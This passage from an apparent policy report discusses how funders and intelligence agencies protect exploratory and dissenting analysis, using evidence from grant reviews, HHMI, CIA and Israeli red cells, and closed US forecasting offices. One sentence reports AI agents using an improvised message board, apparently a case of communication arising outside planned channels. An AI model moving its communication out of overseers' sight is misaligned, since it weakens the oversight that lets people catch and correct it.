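The estimate is not very secure because it depends on adjusting for differences between proposals. The researchers could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so they adjusted for each proposal's topic, format and author. Without adjustment, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so it is detectable only when comparing proposals that are otherwise alike. Boudreau and colleagues argue that reviewers misjudge ideas outside what they know, but concede that very novel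 proposals may simply have worse prospects.

The evidence about expertise is firmer because the random assignment makes it possible to identify a cause. Reviewers closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers, probably because the closer reviewers saw more of its faults. Replacing specialists with outsiders would therefore raise scores, but it would not help novel proposals in particular, since distant reviewers penalized novelty about as much as close ones did. Hiding authors' names doesn't remove the penalty either.

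### Whether patience changes what researchers do

Money for exploration is wasted if researchers use it to continue their existing work. The best evidence that researchers don't do this comes from American biology, where two large funders treat scientists very differently.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appoints investigators for seven-year terms (five-year when the scientists in the study below joined) and often renews them. Investigators can change direction without asking permission, and those who aren't renewed lose their funding gradually. The government's National Institutes of Health mostly funds specified projects for shorter periods, and a scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

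Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared the careers of scientists under the two systems. They couldn't simply compare averages, because Howard Hughes picks people who are already outstanding. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They took 73 investigators whom Howard Hughes had appointed in the mid-1990s, and as a comparison group 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on government grants.
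2. From each scientist's record before the appointments, they estimated the probability that Howard Hughes would choose that person. They then weighted the comparison group so that scientists who looked like plausible choices counted for more. Statisticians call this propensity-score weighting.
3. They compared changes instead of levels:

effect = (Howard Hughes after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

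The third step removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lasting gap in talent.

Howard Hughes investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers changed, which suggests they took up new subjects.

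Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra failures as a sign that the investigators took bigger risks. This is only partly convincing, because publishing 39% more papers should produce roughly 39% more bad ones. The growth in very successful papers is harder to explain by higher output. If the estimates are comparable, the share of papers reaching the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41), while the share of failures hardly changed.

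Howard Hughes may have chosen scientists whose promise didn't yet show in their records, and weighting can't correct for that. It also gives its investigators generous funding and prestige as well as patience, so patience may explain only part of their success.

A laboratory experiment avoids both problems but is less realistic. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each player began with a letter from the previous manager, who recommended a recipe and price for a stand in the business district and admitted never having tried anywhere else. Players could fine-tune that plan or move and start again, a small version of the choice between exploitation and exploration that March described. The best site was by the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so players who moved there usually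 lost money at first.

The researchers assigned players at random to five payment schemes.

| Payment scheme | Rounds spent away from the original site, first half | Players at the best site in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% |
| As above, but the game ends at half-time if early profits are low | 47% | 45% |
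| As above, with a payment to players whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

Players who lost nothing by failing in the first half and were paid for success in the second explored most, did best, and earned the highest average profits over the whole game. This benefit almost disappeared when low profits could end the game early, even though players could reach the required profit simply by following the old manager's advice. Paying players whose game ended early restored some of the exploration. The final-round figures for the last two schemes leave out players whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso include them, the payment's effect on finding the best site is no longer statistically significant.

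The fixed-wage result is the most relevant to anyone designing a protected fund. Players on a fixed wage also risked nothing by exploring, yet they explored less, and less carefully, than players with a reward at the end. Only 55% of them kept proper notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of players under the best scheme. Protection alone led to some exploration, but a later reward made it more systematic.

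This is one experiment, with 46 to 78 players per scheme. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

### What carries over to hazards

Neither study measured the discovery of hazards. Citations reflect how useful other scientists found a paper, but an early warning about an unfamiliar danger may attract few readers until the danger is obvious. In the lemonade game, the researchers had placed a better site on the map, so anyone who kept exploring was bound to benefit, whereas a team looking for unlisted AI risks can't be sure that exploring will be worthwhile.

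The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also chooses from scientists with long records in established fields. Hardly anyone has a record of finding AI hazards that nobody had listed, so a funder would have much less to go on and would pick the wrong people more often. With long terms, it would then pay those people for years.

Biologists also mostly own the equipment they need, but an AI researcher with a five-year grant still can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. A funder could negotiate access for all its grantees at once, which would give independent researchers a better chance than applying to each company alone.

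The effect of the review date does carry over to AI research. In both settings, people whose income depended on early results stayed closer to what already worked. There is no obvious reason AI researchers would respond differently, and they have at least as many safe projects to choose instead.

### Ways to protect the money

**An open-topic share.** The plainest device is to set aside part of the budget for hazards on none of the funder's lists. The details decide whether it works:

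1. The funder fixes the amount before any proposals arrive.
2. Staff admit a proposal only if its hazard was missing from the lists when the call opened.
3. Reviewers rank these proposals only against each other.
4. The funder carries unspent money forward to the next open round.

The third step directly addresses the problem that Boudreau and colleagues found. If every proposal in the pool is unusual, a penalty for unusual proposals affects the ranking much less. The fourth step stops staff from moving the money to a strong proposal on a listed topic because the year was weak. Applicants will abuse this arrangement by describing familiar work in unfamiliar words, and somebody has to reject those proposals even when they are good.

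**Delegated grant-makers.** The funder gives several people a budget each and lets them spend it without a committee's approval. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, has done this for AI safety. A researcher with an odd idea needs to convince only one grant-maker. However, grant-makers can also use this freedom to fund their friends or a pet theory. Publishing every grant with the grant-maker's connections to the recipient helps limit favoritism, and choosing grant-makers from different fields helps limit the influence of any one pet theory.

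**Funding people instead of projects.** A proposal has to say what the researcher will find out, but researchers doing exploratory work often don't know. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoids this problem by choosing people instead of projects. Open Philanthropy went part of the way with some of its grants, which gave start-up money to new academic laboratories and general support to research organisations. A funder could go further by promising not to review results for the first two or three years, and by guaranteeing perhaps a year's salary to anyone it then dropped. The lemonade experiment suggests that such a guarantee encourages exploration, though less than removing the threat of being dropped altogether. Funding people favours applicants who already have a reputation, often for work on listed topics.

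A prize pays for work already done, so the funder doesn't have to guess who will succeed. The researcher bears the risk instead, which makes prizes a poor fit for a search that will probably find nothing. They work better for collecting observations that people already have, such as strange behaviour an engineer noticed months ago and never wrote up. OpenAI's contest instead favoured fully developed attacks. The medical school that Boudreau and colleagues studied used a better sequence. It first paid $2,500 for each of the 12 best short ideas, then opened $1 million in seed grants for research that built on them. An AI safety funder could similarly pay for an unexplained observation first and then for its investigation.

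**Partial lotteries.** In a partial lottery, reviewers remove unsound or ineligible proposals, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. Some funders also let reviewers pick a few clear winners first. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy has tried it for small grants. The method suits peer review because reviewers' scores are noisy. At the medical school, the identity of the proposal explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and the identity of the reviewer explained another 19%. A lottery also produces two similar groups, one funded and one not, so the funder can later check what the money achieved. But it helps a novel proposal only if the proposal passes the initial review. Reviewers therefore need a narrow question, such as whether the work is feasible and safe to carry out. If they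 score its likely impact, they will reintroduce the penalty on novelty before the draw.

### How large a share, and for how long

A tenth of Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have been $4 million. At an assumed $200,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 20 explorers for one year or 4 explorers for five years. Both plans provide 80 quarters of work. If each explorer has a 2% chance of a discovery per quarter, the illustrative figure used earlier, either plan has about an 80% chance of finding at least one hazard.

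Although the odds are equal, the two options have different strengths and weaknesses. Twenty people will start from more varied ideas, and one of them may happen to look in the right place. But each would have to start looking for the next grant within months, under roughly the same conditions that kept lemonade sellers in the business district. Four people with five years could follow a puzzling result wherever it led, but they might all come from the same small circle and think alike.

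A funder could combine the two by making twelve one-year grants, for $2.4 million, and then extending the two most promising by four years each with the remaining $1.6 million. This would also fund 80 quarters of research. But it requires a review after one year, and choosing the two by their discoveries would bring back the early threat that did so much harm in the experiment. Staff could instead judge each researcher's record of what they examined and ruled out. A researcher who found nothing could then win an extension, while one who spent the year improving a known test would have little in the record to support one.

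## Intelligence red cells in the United States and Israel

A *red cell* is a small group inside an organisation whose job is to produce analysis that departs from the accepted view. Unlike outside researchers on a grant, its members read their organisation's secrets and can send papers to its leaders. The CIA has had such a unit since 2001, and Israeli military intelligence since shortly after the October 1973 war.

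### The American plan of 1974

Egypt and Syria surprised both Israeli and American intelligence when they attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Three days earlier, a CIA report had relayed a Syrian officer's explanation that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. William Colby, who had just become director of central intelligence, wanted his analysts' work to include an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) traces what became of the idea.

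Colby's staff interviewed senior intelligence managers and finished a proposal in November 1974. Most of the managers disliked it. Some argued that people who play devil's advocate drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are acting. George Carver, who supervised the drafting of the main national estimates, said it was rash to assume that majorities are always wrong, though they sometimes are. He also thought a dissent that the analysts did not believe would only confuse policymakers.

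The options ranged from an occasional challenger to an office as large as the one it would challenge. Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any effect.

Richard Shryock, whose division wrote the proposal, wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and had not read all the current intelligence. In February 1975, Colby's deputy Samuel Wilson suggested a compromise in which senior officials would appoint a devil's advocate only for estimates that were unusually important, controversial, or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

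A year later, the CIA tried a different kind of challenge. A presidential advisory board distrusted the agency's estimates of Soviet strength, so the CIA's director and a committee of the board picked outside experts, known as Team B, to study the same intelligence. Two of the three Team B panels worked quietly and constructively. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the CIA's analysts, and someone soon leaked it. The choice of challengers can largely determine what they conclude. A commission that later investigated the false reports of Iraqi weapons said a flaw of Team B was that it only argued for a harder line, and it wanted contrarian groups to do more than that.

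### Tenet's instruction

The attacks of September 11, 2001 overcame the resistance. Two days later, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had a team at work. According to an account reposted by the blog Isegoria, he had told Jami Miscik, a senior manager of the CIA's analysts, that he wanted to hear things others didn't tell him and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Tenet chose the name "Red Cell" because it sounded conspiratorial.

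The CIA's analysts had done very little alternative analysis before the September 11 attacks. An inspector general's review found only one example from the group that assessed terrorism, whose analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury" of doing any. The Red Cell's main protection was therefore that its members did not have to write the daily reports, which gave them time for this work.

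Micah Zenko, who studied such units for a book, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* that the original team had six or seven members. None was an expert on terrorism, which was what Tenet wanted, and only one specialised in the Middle East. The others included junior and senior analysts, a case officer, and an analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications.

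It may seem odd to leave out the experts, but a little arithmetic supports the choice. Suppose a decision-maker averages two estimates of some quantity. If their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the error variance of the average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

If one expert's estimate has an error variance of 1, averaging it with the estimate of an equally accurate expert who makes mostly the same mistakes (ρ = 0.9) reduces the variance only to 0.95. Averaging it instead with the estimate of an outsider whose error variance is twice as large, but whose mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), reduces it further, to 0.75.

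The benefit depends on the outsiders making different mistakes. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early Red Cell was too white and too male, and so missed perspectives from the developing world. People from different offices can share assumptions they learned long before joining the CIA.

Staff rotated through the unit. Mark Henshaw, an analyst who later wrote a novel about it, spent three years there, according to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*. Paul Frandano co-directed it for its first four years. A former member recalls in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that the unit studied only terrorism for about a year, until Tenet told it to cover everything the agency followed.

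The CIA director chose the Red Cell's first subject and later widened its remit, while its members chose how to approach each question. The unit was semi-independent but remained inside the CIA, where Miscik and two senior analysts had set it up. Its papers carried the director's title at the top. The CIA does not publish the budgets of its units.

### What the Red Cell wrote

A typical paper was three pages long. "How Usama Might Try to Sink the US Economy" and "The View from Usama's Cave" were early titles. Every paper carried a notice that its purpose was to provoke thought, not to give an authoritative assessment.

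The notice let members speculate freely, but it also gave readers a reason to do nothing. Philip Mudd, then a senior manager in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the papers but always wondered what their writers wanted him to do with them.

One of the unit's reports, released by the CIA (2003), is numbered 102 and dated February 7, 2003, about 17 months after Tenet's instruction. If the numbering began at one, the unit produced about six numbered reports a month. It also wrote "special memoranda" outside the series.

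At least seven papers from the eight weeks before the invasion of Iraq are now public, beginning with the CIA's *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (2003). All seven concern Iraq. The CIA released several of them in response to records requests, so the selection probably reflects what people asked for.

Report 103, the CIA's *Iraq* (2003), concerns the period just after an Iraqi surrender. The Red Cell warned that great powers are often unprepared for a sudden end to fighting. It suggested letting ordinary soldiers surrender with dignity, which might help a new government recruit them, and imposing harsh terms on particular organisations such as the Special Republican Guards. Three months later, the American occupation authority dissolved the entire Iraqi army, which many critics say fed the insurgency. It is unclear whether the officials responsible had read the report.

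Two days before the invasion of Iraq, the CIA's Red Cell considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein agreed to leave the country. *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* (2003) describes how he might stall for time, send a double abroad, or leave a trusted surrogate in charge. It also covers the possibility of a power vacuum that might tempt Iran and Turkey to intervene.

But the paper wrongly assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It warned that Saddam might use them in a surprise attack, or that rebels might seize secret stocks. The Red Cell was created to challenge accepted views, yet in this paper it questioned almost everything about the coming war except the main reason for it. Other Red Cell papers may have doubted that the weapons existed, but these examples show that being free to think differently does not tell anyone which assumption to drop.

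WikiLeaks published two later Red Cell papers in 2010. In one, the Red Cell asked how other countries might react if they came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, which is the kind of uncomfortable question Tenet had asked for. In the other, it instead supported an existing policy by proposing ways to keep French and German voters from turning against the war in Afghanistan.

### Whether it changed a decision

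There is little evidence that the Red Cell changed a decision. A Council on Foreign Relations teaching guide to Zenko's book counts the unit's analyses before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a success. The analyses may have given President Obama a better idea of the odds, but he ordered the raid, and they did not visibly change his choice. Secrecy may hide better examples. A paper can also improve a decision without reversing it, and only the people involved would know.

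According to Zenko, the CIA tried to time the papers to fit the president's schedule and upcoming diplomacy, because officials would ignore a provocative memo about something that was not worrying them. This is sensible, but it gives existing priorities some influence over the unit's work, because the unit will find it harder to write about subjects that aren't on the president's schedule.

Zenko considers the boss's support essential because, without it, a red team doesn't get the money or access it needs and nobody acts on its findings. The Red Cell survived Tenet's departure in 2004, however, and was still operating when Zenko's book came out in 2015, unlike the US intelligence futures group, which has since closed.

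Even hard evidence may not help a team whose leaders are uninterested. In 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel, formed a red team of six or seven security experts. The team repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners, which gave it proof of a kind that the Red Cell's speculative papers could not offer. It reported its findings, but before September 11 the agency's leadership ignored them and did little to make the airlines improve.

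### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israel responded to the surprise attack of 1973 by creating several rival sources of analysis. Military intelligence remained responsible for the national assessment, but the army's regional commands, the foreign ministry, the Mossad and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, also got their own analysts. Military intelligence then set up a unit to criticise its own work. Israelis call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

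*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes the unit's two jobs. The unit writes papers arguing against the analysis departments' conclusions, and it examines sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. The second job is closer to open exploration, because the unit can raise a danger without waiting for someone else to write about it. Its papers go directly to the office of the director of military intelligence and to all major decision-makers, so the managers it criticises cannot stop them.

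Any analyst can also write a "different opinion" memo against the conclusions of their own department, but few do. Kuperwasser suggests this is because departments have already included the dissenting views in their official assessments. Zenko offers a less flattering explanation in another talk for the Council on Foreign Relations. People in a military headquarters may work together for 16 to 20 hours a day, he says, so anyone who challenges the plan is challenging everyone in the room.

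Kuperwasser had led the research division, the main target of the unit's criticism, until the year before he wrote. He praised the unit's officers as experienced and creative, and said analysts respected them. But according to *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), a history of the unit by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, many people, including heads of the research bodies, doubted the unit's value.

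The history's three writers had access to classified documents. The Israeli security think tank INSS reviewed the book in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), which summarises their main finding that the unit was most effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head. Successive chiefs also reorganised the unit according to how much they valued it, and one, Tamir Hayman, made it a civilian body. The right to send papers to anyone gave the unit readers, but its influence still depended on the chief.

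The three would also judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and state their assumptions clearly, rather than by how often it was right. This standard suits an exploratory unit much better than a count of discoveries, since a wrong paper can still be useful. But the unit could then count as a success even when the government makes a disastrous mistake.

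That had already happened on a small scale in 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The devil's advocate had argued from earlier reports that Hezbollah possessed Iranian anti-ship missiles, and naval intelligence disagreed. A missile then hit an Israeli ship whose crew had not switched on its defences, killing four people. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* lists this among cases where the unit's dissent "made an impact", although the dissent had not led the crew to switch on the defences.

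### The warnings of September 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The head of the devil's-advocate unit had disputed the prevailing view of Hamas four times in the preceding weeks, according to a Channel 12 television report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*:

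- On September 21 and again on September 26, the officer sent a paper to senior decision-makers in the army and the government.
- Also on September 26, the officer made the same case at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment meeting.
- On September 27, the officer repeated it at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

Most officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

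This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack, when everyone involved had a reason to remember giving a warning. But its claims are specific, and many recipients could have contradicted them. The published parts of the letter mention no reply from any of them.

The accepted view still prevailed on the night before the attack. Israel Hayom (2026) describes a discussion in which the head of Israel's Southern Command reviewed the suspicious and reassuring signs from Gaza and reported that everyone he had consulted put the chance of an attack in the coming hours at almost zero. A later investigation by military intelligence found that analysts had attributed Hamas's unusual behaviour to an exercise or to fear of an Israeli operation. The Syrian officer had explained the massing of troops in 1973 in much the same way.

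The unit was able to act independently up to the point of delivery. It chose to dispute its own service's central judgement, and its papers reached everyone who mattered. A 2017 newspaper article by William Kaplan, excerpted in Daily Alert, claimed that officials had to consider the unit's reports. But a duty to consider a paper is very hard to enforce, because a reader can fulfil it without responding.

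The readers may also have found the argument weak. The officer explained why Hamas might want a confrontation, but the reported warnings did not describe a mass invasion or give a date. Unit 8200, the part of military intelligence that intercepts communications, had more specific evidence. It had watched Hamas rehearse a raid on a mock army post, and its report contained a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to Lawfare. A sergeant in the unit warned senior officers by email that the plan no longer existed only on paper. One lieutenant colonel answered that it sounded imaginary, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

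The sergeant therefore got a response, but it made no difference, so a duty to respond needs to require more than an answer. In 1982, a panel advising the CIA suggested that a devil's advocate should also list early indicators, the signs people would expect to see if the unpopular view were correct. If Israeli rules had required the research division to reply to the September 21 paper with such a list, training for large raids would have been an obvious item, and anyone who checked for it would have found Unit 8200's report. The strange signs that night might then have looked less like an exercise.

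This is easy to say in hindsight, and officials who are confident enough can explain away a list of indicators too. The Hoover Institution traces the failure to beliefs about Hamas that elected leaders and officials had shared for more than a decade. A better procedure might have required them to state those beliefs and the evidence against them, but it could not have made them change their minds.

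### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested devil's advocates in the laboratory. Participants typically read about a business problem and an expert's recommendation, then make a decision. In the devil's-advocate condition, they also read a critique of the recommendation. Others read a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, a technique called dialectical inquiry.

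Individual experiments gave conflicting results, so Schwenk (1989) pooled them in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that a 1990 review by Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from past research that both techniques work better than relying on an expert alone.

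A critic therefore seems better than no critic. But participants in these experiments usually meet the devil's advocate once and have no reason to distrust them, while an intelligence officer may read the same unit's objections every week for years, knowing that the unit has to object.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which the researchers had asked one member to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the other members to more original ideas, even when compared with a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned position. Assigned dissent tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

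The two sets of findings are consistent, because Schwenk's reviews compared a devil's advocate with no dissent, while Nemeth compared one with real dissent. De Dreu and Weingart also describe an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options before the discussion. An organisation would therefore do better to recruit people who already disagree than to assign the role to whoever is free. Tenet did something like this when he asked for the CIA's "loose cannons".

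De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict intensifies. Frandano recalled that Tenet had told the Red Cell to "piss off senior analysts", and some were angry that non-experts were questioning their work. The Israeli unit's historians recommend a middle course between confrontation and conversation, because analysts who feel personally attacked may stop inviting the critics to their meetings.

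### When dissent becomes a ritual

At the launch of Zenko's book, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, raised the main objection, that once a group calls itself a red team, people can dismiss its members as gadflies whose job is to disagree. Zenko conceded much of this, saying that colleagues had grown used to the Red Cell thinking differently. An organisation can then cite its dissenters as proof that it is open-minded without listening to them.

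Devil's advocacy can become a ritual when the advocate challenges every judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an agency's major judgements are badly wrong. If the advocate writes a paper against every major judgement, the chance that a challenged judgement is wrong is still 5%. If the advocate instead writes against 60% of the wrong judgements and only 10% of the sound ones, that chance rises to 24%, by Bayes' rule, which gives a busy minister more reason to read the paper. The drawback is that the selective advocate never writes about 40% of the wrong judgements.

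Supporters of red cells reply that selective use, rotation and senior backing can keep dissent from becoming routine. The calculation supports selective use, provided the unit itself chooses which judgements to challenge. Wilson's 1975 compromise would have let senior intelligence officials choose the papers, and they might not think to challenge a judgement that everyone found obvious.

Rotation brings in people who have not yet absorbed the unit's habits, as turnover did in March's simulation. It can also make them cautious, because an analyst on a three-year posting will probably need a job afterwards from one of the managers whose work the Red Cell criticises. A guaranteed next post would help, though neither the CIA nor Israeli military intelligence is known to offer one.

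The Israeli case complicates the argument about senior backing. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence in September 2023, had supported the publication of the unit's history and was thanked for it. His service honoured the tradition of dissent, circulated the unit's papers and gave the unit's head a place in the weekly debate. Such backing can keep a unit open for fifty years, but acting on its conclusions is a separate and much more demanding commitment. Here, it might have meant moving troops to the Gaza border during a holiday because of an argument that most experts rejected.

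### Challenging a judgement and finding a new subject

A devil's advocate starts with a judgement that somebody else has made, while a horizon-scanning unit looks for subjects on which nobody has made one. Even the devil's advocate's task can be difficult, because analysts often state their arguments too vaguely to attack, as the Israeli unit's historians complain.

A red cell at an AI developer could dispute a finding that a new model is too weak to help with a biological weapon, using the test results, the threshold and the reasoning behind the finding. When an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026, there was no comparable finding to dispute, because someone first had to decide that the behaviour warranted one.

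The Red Cell's speculative papers and the Israeli unit's studies of sudden change come closer to this work, but most of the known examples concern enemies and countries that the agencies already watched. Intelligence red cells and AI risk teams also need different resources. Miscik wanted the Red Cell's members to recombine existing reports in different ways, which requires little more than clever people, security clearances and time. This method can reveal patterns that specialists missed, but it can't produce new observations, so an AI team looking for unlisted hazards would also have to run its own experiments.

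## Three US offices that depended on their leaders' support

The CIA's Red Cell continued after the director who created it left. Three other American units had small specialist staffs, time away from daily work and access to senior officials, but their leaders still closed them or deprived them of resources. They are the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, and the Office of Risk Assessment at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

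### The Pentagon's long-range office

The Office of Net Assessment opened in 1973 to advise the defence secretary and deputy secretary directly. A *net assessment* compares the current and likely future military strength of the United States and other countries to identify future threats and opportunities. The Department of Defense's (2026) summary of the office's directive names no particular country or technology, so the director had wide freedom to choose subjects.

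A comparison over decades can reveal things that an annual review misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States spends 100 units a year on its navy and a rival spends 20, but American spending grows by 1% a year and the rival's by 8%. An official who checks every year sees a lead of 5 to 1, then 4.7 to 1, and has little reason to worry. The rival catches up when

20 × 1.08ᵗ = 100 × 1.01ᵗ, so t = ln 5 ÷ ln(1.08/1.01) ≈ 24 years

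The Office of Net Assessment looked 20 to 30 years ahead, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Looking that far ahead matters because warships take many years to design and build and then serve for decades, so a navy that waits 20 years to start responding to a threat will be late. An assessment also has to consider how one side's weapons would fare against the other's, which can't be judged from spending totals.

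The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019) requested $18.1 million for the office's programme and another $2.1 million to pay ten civilian staff. The programme money, about nine-tenths of the total, was mainly for research that drew on outside experts. Officials justified the request by saying that other Pentagon research dealt with current policy or the near future.

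Andrew Marshall, the first director, ran the office from 1973 until January 2015 and served a dozen defence secretaries. Because the office reported directly to the defence secretary, no under secretary could soften its reports before the secretary read them. In a 2025 article for the defence think tank CNAS, Andrew Krepinevich, an analyst who once worked in the office, credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge several decades early.

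It is hard to know how much this impressive finding proves, because an office that studies many possible rivals for forty years will probably be right about one of them. To judge the office's skill, a reader would also need its other long-range warnings, including those that did not come true, but most of its assessments were secret.

### The order of March 2025

On March 13, 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office's "disestablishment". Managers had to reassign its staff and cancel its research contracts. Hegseth's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would plan to rebuild the office "in alignment with the Department's strategic priorities", as quoted in The Federalist's *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025).

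That is an unusually open statement that existing priorities would determine the office's work. The office was useful largely because it could study matters that were not yet priorities. A defence secretary is entitled to want research that supports current plans, but the Pentagon already had many other offices producing it.

Pressure of this kind had started years earlier. Randy Forbes, a congressman until 2017, worried that Pentagon leaders were limiting the office so that it could not question the military's direction, according to Defense Daily's *Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment’s Role*. Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, recounts that when Marshall retired, the Pentagon chose a successor, James Baker, who would move the office towards nearer threats. Appointing a new director draws less attention than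 closing a unit, and it can redirect the unit without an announcement about priorities.

*The Washington Post* reported on October 24, 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. Its budget is also smaller, according to the encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment*. In August 2026 the Pentagon's historians still listed the director's post among "former and disestablished" positions, a heading that also covers posts reduced in rank. They named no director after Baker. Both accounts could be true if the office exists again but its head no longer ranks among the secretary's principal advisers.

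The Pentagon kept a small budget line for the office after ordering it closed, but this did not keep any staff in their jobs. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* shows that the Pentagon requested $3.5 million for the office's technology research in a budget released on June 30, 2025, more than three months after the closure order. Officials may have been planning for the rebuilt office, or may simply have repeated the previous year's request.

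### The case for closing it

Senator Charles Grassley supported the closure and called the office a waste of about $20 million a year. He had written letters in 2020 about how it managed its contracts. Some of the contracts had gone to Stefan Halper, an academic who was also an FBI informant during the bureau's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

The contracts gave the new administration both a political and a managerial grievance, and Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, considers the closure partly political. But the managerial complaint still deserves an answer. Ten civilians who commission $18 million of research are responsible for about $1.8 million each, and they must also write their own assessments. Small units, which reformers like because they are nimble, have few people to check whether a contractor's report was worth the price. Tighter auditing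 would have dealt with this without closing the office.

Supporters point out that the office cost little. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) puts its spending at $10–20 million a year, against a Pentagon budget of $850 billion. At $20 million, it would pay for itself if its advice improved the use of one dollar in every 42,500. But the same argument applies to any office this small, including a useless one, so it doesn't show whether this office improved any decisions.

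The better argument for keeping the office is that few others in the department did the same job. Yang expects the closure to shift attention towards short-term problems and weaken the study of Chinese strategy, which would make miscalculation more likely. Universities and think tanks can do some of this work, but they lack access to secret intelligence and a reader at the top of the department. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, also opposed the closure.

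Because the office's reports were secret, outsiders could not settle the dispute by examining its results. Critics could not show that the reports were poor, and defenders mostly relied on former colleagues' memories of the good ones. A panel with security clearances could have read a random sample of twenty-year-old assessments and published a judgement of how well they had held up. That would have helped the office in 2025 if its work was good, and might have led to its earlier closure if its work was bad.

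### The end of *Global Trends*

The Strategic Futures Group was part of the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts that coordinates the judgements of America's intelligence agencies. Every four years the group published its main product, *Global Trends*, a public report on how the world might change over roughly two decades. Earlier editions had raised the possibility of a global pandemic and of greater international migration.

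In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that the group would close. Her office, ODNI, argued in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, her team had also reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis "to propagate a political agenda". ODNI said this agenda ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

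Former officials gave *The New York Times* a different explanation. They said the report's treatment of climate change as a threat had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

ODNI's charge combines two complaints, that the draft broke professional standards and that it conflicted with the president's priorities. The standards require analysts, for example, to explain how reliable their sources are and to consider other interpretations. An independent reviewer could check the draft against those rules and might find that it failed. But disagreement with the president's priorities is not a sign of bias. If a twenty-year forecast never conflicted with the current government's plans, readers would have good reason to suspect its writers of flattery.

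Both sides could also be partly right. Analysts who mostly agree with one another about climate change can write carelessly about it, and an administration that dislikes the subject can use that as a reason to close their group. A reviewer outside Gabbard's chain of command could have judged the chapter's quality separately from the administration's dislike of the subject, and either corrected the chapter or recommended publishing it with a dissent attached.

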